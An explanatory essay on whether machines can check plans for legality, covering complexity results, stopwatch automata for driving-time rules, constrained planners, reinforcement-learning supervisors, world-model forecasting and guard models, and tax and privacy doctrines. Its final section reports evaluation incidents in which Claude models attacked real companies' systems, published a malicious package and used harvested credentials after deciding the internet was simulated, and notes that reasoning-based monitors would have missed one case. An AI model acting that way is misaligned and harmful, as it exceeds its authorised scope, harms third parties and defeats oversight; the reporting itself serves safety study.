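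### The cost of checking every branch

A plan with ten independent either/or choices has 1,024 possible traces, and one with forty has more than a trillion. A checker therefore needs a way to check the plan without going through each trace, and whether it can do so depends on how complicated the duties are.

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved that checking full compliance is coNP-complete even for one duty that is always in force, if the duty is written as a logical formula. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer always has a short proof that can be checked quickly, which here is a single unlawful trace. But no known method quickly finds such a trace, or rules one out, in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

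The proof turns a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a formula is true no matter which of its parts are true, into a compliance problem. For each part, it adds a choice to the plan between making that part true and making it false. The only duty is to keep the whole formula true throughout. The plan is then fully compliant exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast compliance checker would also solve the original problem quickly.

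Checking is much easier if each trigger, requirement and deadline is a *literal*, meaning a single fact or its negation, such as "barriers up" or "trench not open". For this case, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, gave a method that takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The plan must have no loops, and its blocks must be properly nested. The method turns the plan into a tree and looks for patterns that would break a duty, such as a trigger followed by a deadline with the requirement missing in between. It starts with individual steps and combines the results into larger blocks, so it never has to list the traces.

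It can be harder to find one lawful trace than to confirm that all of them are lawful:

| Duties | Is every trace lawful? | Is any trace lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, literals only | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Several, always in force, literals only | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One, conditional, literals only | polynomial time | unknown in 2022 |
| Several, conditional, literals only | polynomial time | NP-complete |
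| Any of these, with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

To confirm that every trace is lawful, a checker can test each duty separately, because breaching any one of them makes a trace unlawful. A lawful trace has to satisfy all the duties at once, and a choice that satisfies one may break another. NP-complete problems are hard in much the same way as coNP-complete ones, except that "yes" answers, rather than "no" answers, have short proofs.

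These results describe the worst case. A plan with three branches has at most eight combinations of choices, and a laptop can check them all immediately, however complicated the duties are. Checking can become hard when a plan has dozens of independent choices and the law makes them interact. Such interactions are common because legal duties often contain words like "and", "or" and "unless". For example, a rule might require lamps around the trench if it is dark and the road is open to traffic.

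Whether the trench is properly lit after a given step depends on what happened earlier. So if a programmer avoided formulas by annotating the steps with a single invented fact, "properly lit", those fixed annotations would be wrong in some traces.

If a checker runs out of time on a large plan, any violation it has already found is still real. Finding no violations is much weaker evidence that the plan is lawful, because an unlawful trace may be among those the checker hasn't ruled out.

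### The fortnight, minute by minute

The driving limits require addition, which is awkward to express with facts that are either true or false. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, treat Regulation 561 as a *model-checking* problem. Engineers use model-checking to test whether a system meets a specification. Here, the system is a driver's record, written as a string with one letter per minute: *d* for driving, *r* for resting and *w* for other work. A fortnight takes 20,160 letters. The specification is the law, written as a formula, and the checker decides whether the string satisfies it.

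The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, which can express statements like "the driver is driving in the next minute" or "the driver rests until the week ends". It has no operator for counting, so to express the 56-hour weekly limit directly, a formula has to list every pattern of driving and not driving that stays within the limit. A week has 10,080 minutes, of which the driver may drive 3,360, and there are more than 10^2784 ways to choose which ones. The formula needs a separate part for each, so it would be too long to write down.

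More powerful logics have other problems. Monadic second-order logic can express the whole Regulation naturally, but the time needed to check its formulas by the standard method can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Versions of temporal logic with built-in time limits can express "within five to eight minutes", but the standard ones cannot add up separate stretches of driving, which the weekly limit requires.

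Müller and Joosten's solution is a *stopwatch automaton*, a simple abstract machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states, such as driving, taking a break or doing other work. Its stopwatches run in some states and pause in others. Changing state may require the stopwatch readings to meet a condition, and may reset the stopwatches.

For instance, one stopwatch enforces the rule on breaks. It runs while the driver drives, pauses during other work and resets after a 45-minute break. If it passes four and a half hours (270 minutes), the machine can never leave the driving state, so it cannot accept the record. The stopwatch stops counting at 271 minutes because every value above 270 is equally unlawful. The full machine covers the whole Regulation except for some rules, such as those on trucks with two drivers. It has twelve states and uses 17 constants from the text.

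To check the fortnightly limit, the machine needs a stopwatch for the current week's driving and a memory cell for the previous week's. When the week changes, it should copy the stopwatch's value into the cell and reset the stopwatch. The firm's driver does 45 hours in the first week, so the cell holds 2,700 minutes. If the driver goes straight home on the second Friday, the stopwatch also reaches 2,700. The sum is 5,400 minutes, exactly the 90-hour limit, so the plan passes. With the detour, the sum is 5,460 minutes and the plan fails.

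The machine printed in Müller and Joosten's text has two errors. Its instructions reset the stopwatch before copying its value, so the cell always receives zero. They also test the two-week total only at the end of the record, so a driver could do 100 hours in the first two weeks of three and still pass. Both errors are easy to correct, but they show that specialists can get a rule wrong even when translating it into a precise formal language.

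The checker could also be slow. The guaranteed upper limit on its running time includes the number of possible combinations of stopwatch settings, roughly 10^40 for the Regulation. Müller and Joosten prove that a general checker for such machines probably can't avoid this kind of growth as the number of stopwatches rises. In practice, one driver's record reaches only a tiny fraction of these combinations, and a program that checks only driving totals just has to do addition. The limit matters more for Müller and Joosten's larger goal of a single checker that would accept any law of this type.

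### Judging a record and finding a schedule

Checking a finished record is a different problem from finding a lawful schedule. An inspector checks whether one string of letters is lawful, while a planner has to extend the record so far without breaking the law. In Müller and Joosten's version of the planning problem, the driver wants a lawful schedule with as much driving as possible in the next week, or a report that none exists.

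There are about 10^4809 ways to fill a week with driving, rest and other work, too many to try them all. The scheduling algorithm instead builds a schedule minute by minute. For each possible state of the machine and its stopwatches, it keeps only the partial schedule with the most driving. It can discard the others because once two histories reach the same state, the law treats them alike. At the end, it picks the best schedule that the machine accepts and traces it back to the beginning. The guaranteed running time is similar to that for judging a record of the same total length.

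This works because the machine summarises everything about the past that still matters. In other languages, the gap between checking one record and deciding whether any lawful record exists is much larger. With linear temporal logic, checking a finite record takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a lawful one exists is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

For the haulage firm, a scheduler would allow at most 45 hours of driving in the week after a 45-hour week, or 40 hours after a 50-hour week. A scheduler that maximises driving will tend to produce plans exactly at the limit, so even a short delay on the road could make them unlawful.

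The same kind of algorithm can test the law itself. If it finds no lawful record, nobody can comply with the law as formalised, and either the legislators or the programmers have made a mistake.

### Planners with built-in constraints

A system that makes its own plans can check each step before adding it, so that it never completes an unlawful plan. Weld and Etzioni (1994) designed such a planner for software agents in *The First Law of Robotics*, though they were more concerned with harm than with law. In one of their examples, an agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. In another, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

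They defined two types of constraint. *Dont-disturb* means no action in the plan may make a certain condition false. For instance, a user could require that every file either remain in place or have a backup on tape. The agent does not have to repair violations that already exist. *Restore* means the agent must put things back by the end of the plan, for example by recompressing any file it had to uncompress. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over a restore constraint.

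Before adding an action, the planner compares each of its effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If there is a threat, it has four options:

- *Disavow*: ignore the threat because the effect was already true at the start.
- *Confront*: if the action is harmful only under some condition, make that condition false first.
- *Evade*: arrange things so that the effect no longer violates the constraint, for example by copying the file to tape before deleting it.
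- *Refuse*: drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Each comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Planning as a whole can still be slow, because the planner may have to search much longer for a safe plan and might never find one.

This scheme covers only part of the law. Dont-disturb constraints work for prohibitions, but many laws require people to do something, such as rest or report a spill, and an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. The ranking is also wrong for legal duties to clean up. If the contractor's robot has a restore constraint on the trench but the boss orders it to leave the trench open, it will obey the boss. Weld and Etzioni did not claim that theirs was the right way to formalise harm. They assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its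 surroundings, that only the agent changes them, and that every action has a predictable effect.

### Supervisors for learning agents

Some agents do not write down a plan. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns which action to choose in each situation. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) added a separate program, a *normative supervisor*, to an agent that plays Pac-Man. They prohibited the agent from eating vulnerable ghosts, which normally earns points.

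Before each move, the supervisor translates the position into facts and applies rules in defeasible deontic logic, which combines duties with rules that have exceptions. It removes the forbidden moves, and the agent chooses the best of the rest. The rules are cautious, so they forbid any move that *could* lead to eating a ghost. Each test below covers 1,000 games:

| | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
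|---|---|---|
| Games won | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Average score | 1,608 | 1,210 |
| Blue ghosts eaten per game | 0.87 | 0.023 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The supervisor prevented about 97 percent of the violations. The agent did not lose more games as a result, but its score fell because eating ghosts is worth many points. The programmers can also change the rules without retraining the agent.

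The remaining violations show the limits of checking one move at a time. Pac-Man sometimes gets stuck between two ghosts or in a corner, where every available move could break the rule. The mistake was the earlier move that took him there, which was allowed at the time. Similarly, a truck driver who passes the last parking area with ten minutes of driving time left has not yet broken the rule on breaks, but soon will.

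When every move is forbidden, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil" by counting how many rules each move satisfies and how many it breaks. This gives every violation equal weight, although the law treats some as more serious than others. For a legality check, reporting that no lawful move remains would be more useful.

Penalising violations during training can make an agent look further ahead, so that it learns to avoid situations where every option breaks a rule. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor to decide when to penalise the agent. The agent learned to avoid violations as a separate goal alongside its ordinary one, and this worked whatever the size of the penalty. Other methods add penalties and rewards into a single total, and an agent trained that way will break a rule whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the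 penalty.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed how to calculate penalties that are large enough. Their method covers achievement and maintenance obligations and lets the programmer rank them. They tested it on a simulated merchant who had to reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. The merchant crossed it but avoided a second dangerous area, even though the route through that one offered more goods to sell. When given only the rule against entering dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out.

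The researchers prove that an agent which learns the best behaviour under these penalties will, on average, commit as few violations as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked duty. However, this average can give less weight to later violations, which the law does not do. Calculating the penalties for just two rules on a small map took about two and a half hours, a computation time the researchers call steep. Their learning method is also unsuitable for complex environments.

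*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a logic in which duties can refer to probabilities, which suits agents whose actions have uncertain results. It does not yet deal with conflicts between duties.

### Traffic rules as formulas

Automated vehicles have to plan in fractions of a second, and their engineers need traffic law in a form that a computer can test just as quickly. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. In 2017 three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, proposed a formula for the minimum distance:

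```
d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)
```

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and *t* is the rear vehicle's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear vehicle accelerates at rate *a* until it reacts, then brakes at rate *b_r*, while the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at rate *b_f*. The first three terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front vehicle covers. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

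Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the reaction time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b_r* is 5 and *b_f* is 8. The minimum distance is then about 41 metres. If the rear vehicle can brake at 6 instead of 5, the distance falls to about 30 metres. The Convention specifies none of these numbers, so the engineers or a regulator must choose them.

Other researchers have translated longer sets of rules. In 2017 Albert Rizaldi and colleagues formalised part of the German law on overtaking, using software that checks mathematical proofs. In 2020 Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues formalised rules for German motorways in a temporal logic with time limits, drawing on court decisions as well as the written law. A vehicle can test a planned path of a few seconds against such formulas and discard it if it fails. The result also depends on where the other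 vehicles will be in those few seconds, which the formulas do not predict.

### The argument from undecidability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm, however much time it has, can decide for every computer program whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to essentially every question about what programs do. Because a plan may involve running a program, it seems to follow that no machine can decide for every possible plan whether it is lawful.

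Suppose the driver has already driven 90 hours, and the plan is to run a program and drive for another hour if the program ever stops. The plan leads to a violation if and only if the program stops. A checker that judged all such plans correctly could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must answer correctly for *every* plan. There are three ways to avoid it.

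A plan without loops has a finite number of traces, so a checker could in principle examine them all. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues point out that a plan with loops can have infinitely many traces unless there is a limit on how often each loop can repeat. The driver's plan has such a limit because it ends after a fortnight. If the program has not stopped by then, the extra hour falls outside the plan.

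Designers can also restrict the language used to write plans or laws. Müller and Joosten's stopwatches have upper limits, so their machine has finitely many possible states. Without those limits, two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero are enough to imitate any computer program, which makes the checking problem undecidable. It is also undecidable whether a set of ordinary constraints on behaviour is consistent. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by using dont-disturb constraints, which can never contradict each other because an agent can satisfy all of them by changing nothing.

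The last option is a cautious approximation, which approves a plan only if it can prove that the plan is lawful and flags everything else. Within its formal model, such a checker never misses a violation, but it also flags some lawful plans. In the example, it would flag the plan unless it could prove that the program runs forever. Compilers for many programming languages likewise reject some harmless programs because they cannot verify that those programs are safe.

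Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to checking schedules, construction projects or tax returns. It also gives no reason to prefer general intelligence to narrow systems, since Turing's proof applies to every algorithm. The objection is stronger when an agent's plan includes running unfamiliar software or writing new programs along the way. A cautious checker would then have to flag a large share of plans, including many harmless ones, and its users might start ignoring it or turn it off.

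## Can a machine forecast the facts on which legality turns?

The checkers in the previous section took the driver's hours as given, but traffic and weather change them. Suppose the haulage firm plans a 55-hour week, with light weeks on either side to stay well within the fortnightly limit. In its records, the hours drivers actually work vary around the planned figure with a standard deviation of one hour. The 56-hour limit is therefore one standard deviation above the plan. If the variation follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the driver will exceed the limit about 16 percent of the time.

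A rule engine that only compares 55 with 56 approves this plan. If the firm schedules such a week every fortnight for a year, it should expect about four violations, and its chance of having none is about 1 percent. To cut the risk to 1 percent in any one week, it would have to plan for about 53.7 hours. The normal curve probably understates the risk of a large overrun, because an accident on the motorway can add three hours, while good conditions rarely save that much. The firm can avoid the problem by adding a branch to the plan that has the driver stop before reaching 56 hours, provided there is somewhere to park.

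### Causation, foresight and intent

For the driving caps, a system has to forecast only one kind of quantity. Laws about harm require more, beginning with causation. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor sent home a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and the watchman died. The hospital had been careless, but it was not liable, because he would have died even with proper treatment. A system that checks a plan for this kind of liability therefore has to forecast what happens both if the plan goes ahead and if it does not. The test also has exceptions. If two people each start a fire big enough to burn down a house, courts generally hold both responsible, even though the house would have burned if only one of them had acted.

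Negligence also depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. In 1961 the Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, decided a case in which oil leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour, caught fire and damaged a wharf. The ship's operators were not liable for the fire, because the trial judge had found that they could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Normally only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so a system does not have to predict every detail of an accident.

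In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $2,000 repair would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $5,000, so skipping the repair is negligent. Courts seldom have such exact numbers, but a forecasting system could supply some of them.

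In criminal law, a forecast can affect which offence someone commits. Under the Model Penal Code, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and knowingly if they are practically certain of the result. The Code attaches no percentages to these terms. A firm whose software reported a 30 percent chance of injury would find it hard to argue that nobody was aware of the risk.

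Many offences, such as speeding, drunk driving and possession of illegal drugs, don't require harm. A criminal conspiracy can be complete before anyone carries out the plan, and a driver who safely spends 57 hours at the wheel in a week has still broken the Regulation. In these cases the system has to forecast the conduct and its circumstances, but not what happens afterwards.

### Three ways to predict what an action will do

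The oldest method is an action model that programmers write by hand. It lists the conditions each action needs and the effects it has, as in Weld and Etzioni's planner. Programmers can add probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a delivery takes five hours and a 20% chance that it takes six. The predictions are easy to check, but the planner cannot predict an effect that nobody listed.

A simulator calculates an action's effects from general rules, such as the physics of braking, while a *world model* learns them from records of what happened after earlier actions. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), for instance, describes one for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Given the current screen and a proposed action, the model writes a description of what will change. A learned model can include effects that no programmer thought of, as long as they occurred in its training data.

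The third method is to describe the situation to a general-purpose language model and ask what will happen. This can be done for almost any plan without preparation, but the answer may be wrong.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared prompted language models with small ones trained as world models. Each model received the history of an interaction and the next action, and had to predict the environment's response. The figures are the percentage of exactly correct predictions. The first two rows give the best result from seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the last row gives a 7-billion-parameter model trained on records of such interactions:

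| | Household tasks | Science tasks | Text games | Online shop | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Prompted, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 66.1 | 0 |
| Small trained model | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

Exact matching is a harsh test when the same state can be described in different words, as in the text games. Even so, the small model made fewer errors than much larger ones in every environment, and almost none in the two most orderly. A narrow system can evidently forecast well within a bounded setting.

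General-purpose models had improved by mid-2026, but prediction was still difficult for them. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team tested how well models could predict what software would return, using 2,170 real moments in seven kinds of software environment, such as web browsers and command lines. Another language model compared each prediction with the software's real output and scored it for factual accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. The team's own model, trained to make these predictions, had the best average score, 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 came second with 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities.

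Some of these errors come from missing information, not a lack of intelligence. Nobody can predict the contents of a file they have never opened, but they can open it. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) let agents look up the actual values of selected facts as they worked, and the agents ended up with a considerably more accurate picture of their surroundings.

Written instructions help too. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked three older models which of two screens would come next. The models were right 77 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they had to write out a whole procedure, only 50 to 65 percent of their plans matched the correct one. With the relevant page of a tutorial, 85 to 95 percent did.

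Changes that the agent does not cause are harder to predict. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that strong language models had particular trouble with these changes and with arithmetic. Legal consequences often depend on what other people do, so trouble predicting these changes matters more for a legality check than for a text game.

### Twenty steps at 99 percent

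Even a small error rate matters in a long plan. If a system predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it has about an 82 percent chance of getting all of 20 steps right (0.99^20). For 100 steps, the chance is about 37 percent. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) also assumes independence to estimate how often a predicted plan contains at least one error.

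One early mistake, such as a wrong belief about which account is open, can make every later prediction wrong, while many other mistakes don't affect whether the plan is lawful. Li and colleagues measured the overall effect of mistakes by letting agents complete tasks inside a learned world model and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. For household tasks, science tasks and text games, the replayed actions succeeded on average 91 to 96 percent as often as agents working directly in the real environment. For the online shop, the figure was only 67 percent, mainly because search results vary so much.

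Choosing a plan by its forecast can also introduce bias. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), another survey, warns that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. This can happen even when the model's forecasts are unbiased overall. Suppose the firm's software compares ten routes that would all really take 55 hours, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of one hour. The lowest forecast will be about 53.5 hours on average. The software will choose that route and report, on average, a margin of two and a half hours below the legal limit, when the true margin is one hour.

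### Predicting violations before the agent acts

To foresee a violation, a system must predict what will happen and also compare that outcome with explicit rules, as Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafePred*. In one of their examples, an agent clears out old logs. Nothing goes wrong at the time, but auditors later find that they can no longer trace what happened. A model could correctly predict that the logs will disappear and still miss the problem if it has no rule about keeping records.

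Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard model that, at each step of an agent's work, first summarises where things are heading and then judges whether to let the agent continue. They trained it on 75,180 examples from simulated tasks, which another language model had labelled. On a test of long computer tasks, 84.2 percent of runs ended in an unsafe outcome without a guard, 21.1 percent with a version of the guard that did not forecast, and 7.5 percent with the full version.

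The researchers also gave the guard a summary of what actually happened next, which no deployed system could have. Unsafe outcomes fell only a little further, to 5.3 percent. More than two thirds of the remaining failures would therefore have occurred even with perfect foresight, because the guard misjudged outcomes that the summary had described.

Models without such training do worse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had seven models read the first part of a recorded task and predict whether particular later actions would break a rule. The tasks were office workflows, with forecasts up to six actions ahead, and household chores, with forecasts up to three. The models' overall accuracy was often fairly high even though they missed many of the violations. This can happen because violations are uncommon. If 5 actions in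 100 break a rule, a model that never predicts a violation is 95 percent accurate but misses all 5.

Several models missed many more violations when they had to predict more than one action ahead. Some of the additional misses were unavoidable, because the agent in the recording could have gone on to do something else, and the test counted only what it did. None of the seven models tested was among the strongest of late 2026.

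Zhao and colleagues then connected the forecasts to working agents. In one arrangement the agent could ask for a forecast if it wanted one, and in another the forecast could block an action. The results for one agent in the office workflows, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| Arrangement | Rule-following | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Optional forecast | 73.4 | 84.4 |
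| Forecast can block actions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Blocking, with every forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Blocking, after a trial run in a copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent followed the rules best when the forecasts were backwards, presumably because the guard then blocked so much harmless work that the agent had little opportunity to break them. A high safety score therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. The trial run gave accurate information about each action's immediate effects, but the agent still broke rules later in the task. Blocking also used about six times as much text processing as working without forecasts, averaged over the four agents in the study.

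Agents do not always use forecasts well. In one workflow, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without further checks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that requiring agents to consult a world model often made their results worse than leaving the choice to them.

### Forecasting tournaments

Machines do much better on questions about public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament on events from January to May 2026, with questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus compared the leading bots among 173 entrants with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals were only slightly ahead, down from a lead of about 20 points per question a year earlier. On questions from May to August 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie,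 according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute separately compares AI models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its conclusion is the title of its July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

These results show that machines can put sensible probabilities on uncertain events, and some parts of a legality check, such as estimating the chance that a strike will close a port next week, are much like tournament questions. Foreseeing side effects is different because the hardest part is often thinking of them at all, whereas in a tournament someone else has already written the question. A bot can answer "Will this update break the payroll system?" only if it or somebody else first thinks to ask about payroll.

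Public questions also come with news coverage, statistics and sometimes a market price. On ForecastBench, no forecaster has been shown to beat the market prices it is given. There is no market for whether one firm's driver will reach Lyon by six o'clock, and much of the relevant information is private.

A planner's choice also affects what happens, whereas a tournament bot's forecast does not affect how many cars Tesla delivers. The planner has to predict what would happen under each of several plans but will observe the result of only one, so mistakes about the rejected plans may never be discovered. A fair test, unlike the tournaments, would require systems to list the side effects of real plans in advance, with probabilities, and would then count the ones they missed.

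### Lawful steps that add up to an unlawful plan

Some plans are unlawful even though each step would be lawful by itself, sometimes because of the purpose that connects the steps. Tax law addresses this with the step-transaction doctrine. In a "B reorganization", the tax-free takeover from the TAXMAN example, the buyer may pay only in voting stock. Suppose the buyer purchases 15 percent of the shares for cash in March and exchanges its own stock for the rest in April. By itself, the April exchange appears to qualify. But if both steps belong to one plan, the buyer has paid partly in cash, and a tax return that treats the exchange as tax-free is wrong.

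American courts use three tests to decide whether to combine steps. The strictest is met only if the parties had a binding commitment to take the later step when they took the first. The second is met if the steps were parts of a single plan to reach a particular result. The third is met if the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. The tests can give different results, and two of them require knowledge of why the parties acted. A program given only a list of transactions lacks that information.

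Purpose matters even more in the offence of structuring. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It is legal to deposit $9,000, but someone who splits $27,000 into three such deposits to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money is honestly earned. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 three times because those were the week's takings does nothing wrong, though the bank records could look identical.

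The knowledge required for a conviction can also change. In 1994 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 to pay a casino, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress amended the law later that year, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that knowledge, only an intention to avoid the report.

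Privacy law often limits the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data. A hospital, for example, may share a patient's records for treatment but not for just any commercial purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposed a definition of purpose that a computer can apply, under which an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a best plan for achieving that purpose.

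Their main example is a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private clinic that he owns. He says he sent it for a diagnosis, but he also stands to profit. To check the claim, an auditor writes a model with the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each result, and a score for how well each action in each state serves treatment. An algorithm finds the plans with the highest expected score. If none of them includes sending the X-ray to the clinic, the auditor can conclude that the physician did not send it for treatment.

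A best plan cannot contain redundant steps. If the X-ray already shows what is wrong, the physician can make the diagnosis without the clinic, so sending the image there was not for treatment. But a step does not have to be indispensable. If two specialists are equally good, consulting one of them is still for treatment, even though the physician could have consulted the other instead. A test that fails is still for treatment if it had some chance of working and was the best choice at the time.

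The method is better at disproving a purpose than at proving one. Even if sending the X-ray is part of a best plan for treatment, the physician may have done it for the money. The definition also assumes that people plan perfectly, so if the clinic's diagnoses score 8 and a rival specialist's score 9, a physician who honestly preferred the clinic would fail the test. The result depends on scores and probabilities that someone had to write by hand. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge difficulties when a person pursues several purposes at once.

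A conventional planning program fits this definition better than a physician does, because programmers specify the goal it maximises. If the haulage firm's software is written only to reduce fuel costs, an auditor can work out whether an optimal plan would use the drivers' medical records. A language model acting as an agent has no written goal apart from its instructions, so its purposes are harder to establish.

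### Looking for tax shelters by machine

Tax shelters test whether a machine can recognise what a combination of steps achieves. In papers from 2015 and 2016, Hemberg and colleagues simulated how tax evaders and auditors adapt to one another. In 2025, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles let simulated taxpayers try any actions a formalised tax law allowed, and treated unusually profitable sequences as suspicious. Both approaches require someone to formalise the law first. Profit is also only a clue, since many profitable transactions are legitimate.

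*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* gave the legal texts directly to language models instead. Its dataset contains 36 known American tax strategies, 29 of them from the tax authority's public list of suspect transactions. Each has between two and nine steps and took a specialist at least nine hours to write out and verify. The specialists also made a sabotaged version of each strategy by replacing one step so that the plan could not work.

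The researchers asked the models whether each sabotaged strategy was at least viable, meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable legal basis for trying it. The right answer was always no. OpenAI's o3 wrongly accepted 12 of the 36 strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. All three models rejected every strategy when asked whether it was legally correct. That result is not independent, because the researchers had kept revising the sabotaged steps until the models rejected them all.

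Those revisions were made because models given the earlier versions had often invented facts that would let a broken strategy succeed. A model that filled gaps this way during a legality check would assess a more convenient plan than the one it was given.

The same research found that an older model, o1-preview, had produced a tax strategy that worked and appeared to be new, but the models did not produce workable strategies consistently. Even an unreliable generator is useful to a tax authority if experts check its output, because a single real loophole can be worth a great deal. Someone who needs assurance that a particular plan is lawful can tolerate far fewer mistakes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

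### Real systems that were supposed to be simulated

In 2026 several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and a factual question was central to the failure. The exercises asked a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Breaking into a practice target with its owner's consent is lawful, but breaking into a stranger's system is generally a crime. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

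Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases in July. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack, in some cases assuming that the company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model compromised another company's system, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

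Claude Mythos 5 had the right rule but misjudged the facts when it published a malicious software package in the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it had reached was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

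Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models had reasonably believed their prompts. In September, it added a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and withdrew that reading. Its investigators had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but discounted it once committed to a course of action.

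Better information did not always change the model's behavior. The investigators restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model noted that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model took steps outside the exercise in about 45 percent of restarts with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the server was a live machine on the public internet kept the model from uploading the package there. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless as well as biased in its reasoning.

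When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so it is uncertain how they would behave on the real internet.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. One set of monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on that reasoning and classified the targets as simulated. A legality check that takes its facts from the planner can likewise inherit the planner's mistakes. To catch them, it needs independent evidence, such as a record of which machines the agent contacted.

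## What happens when the words of the law do not settle the case?

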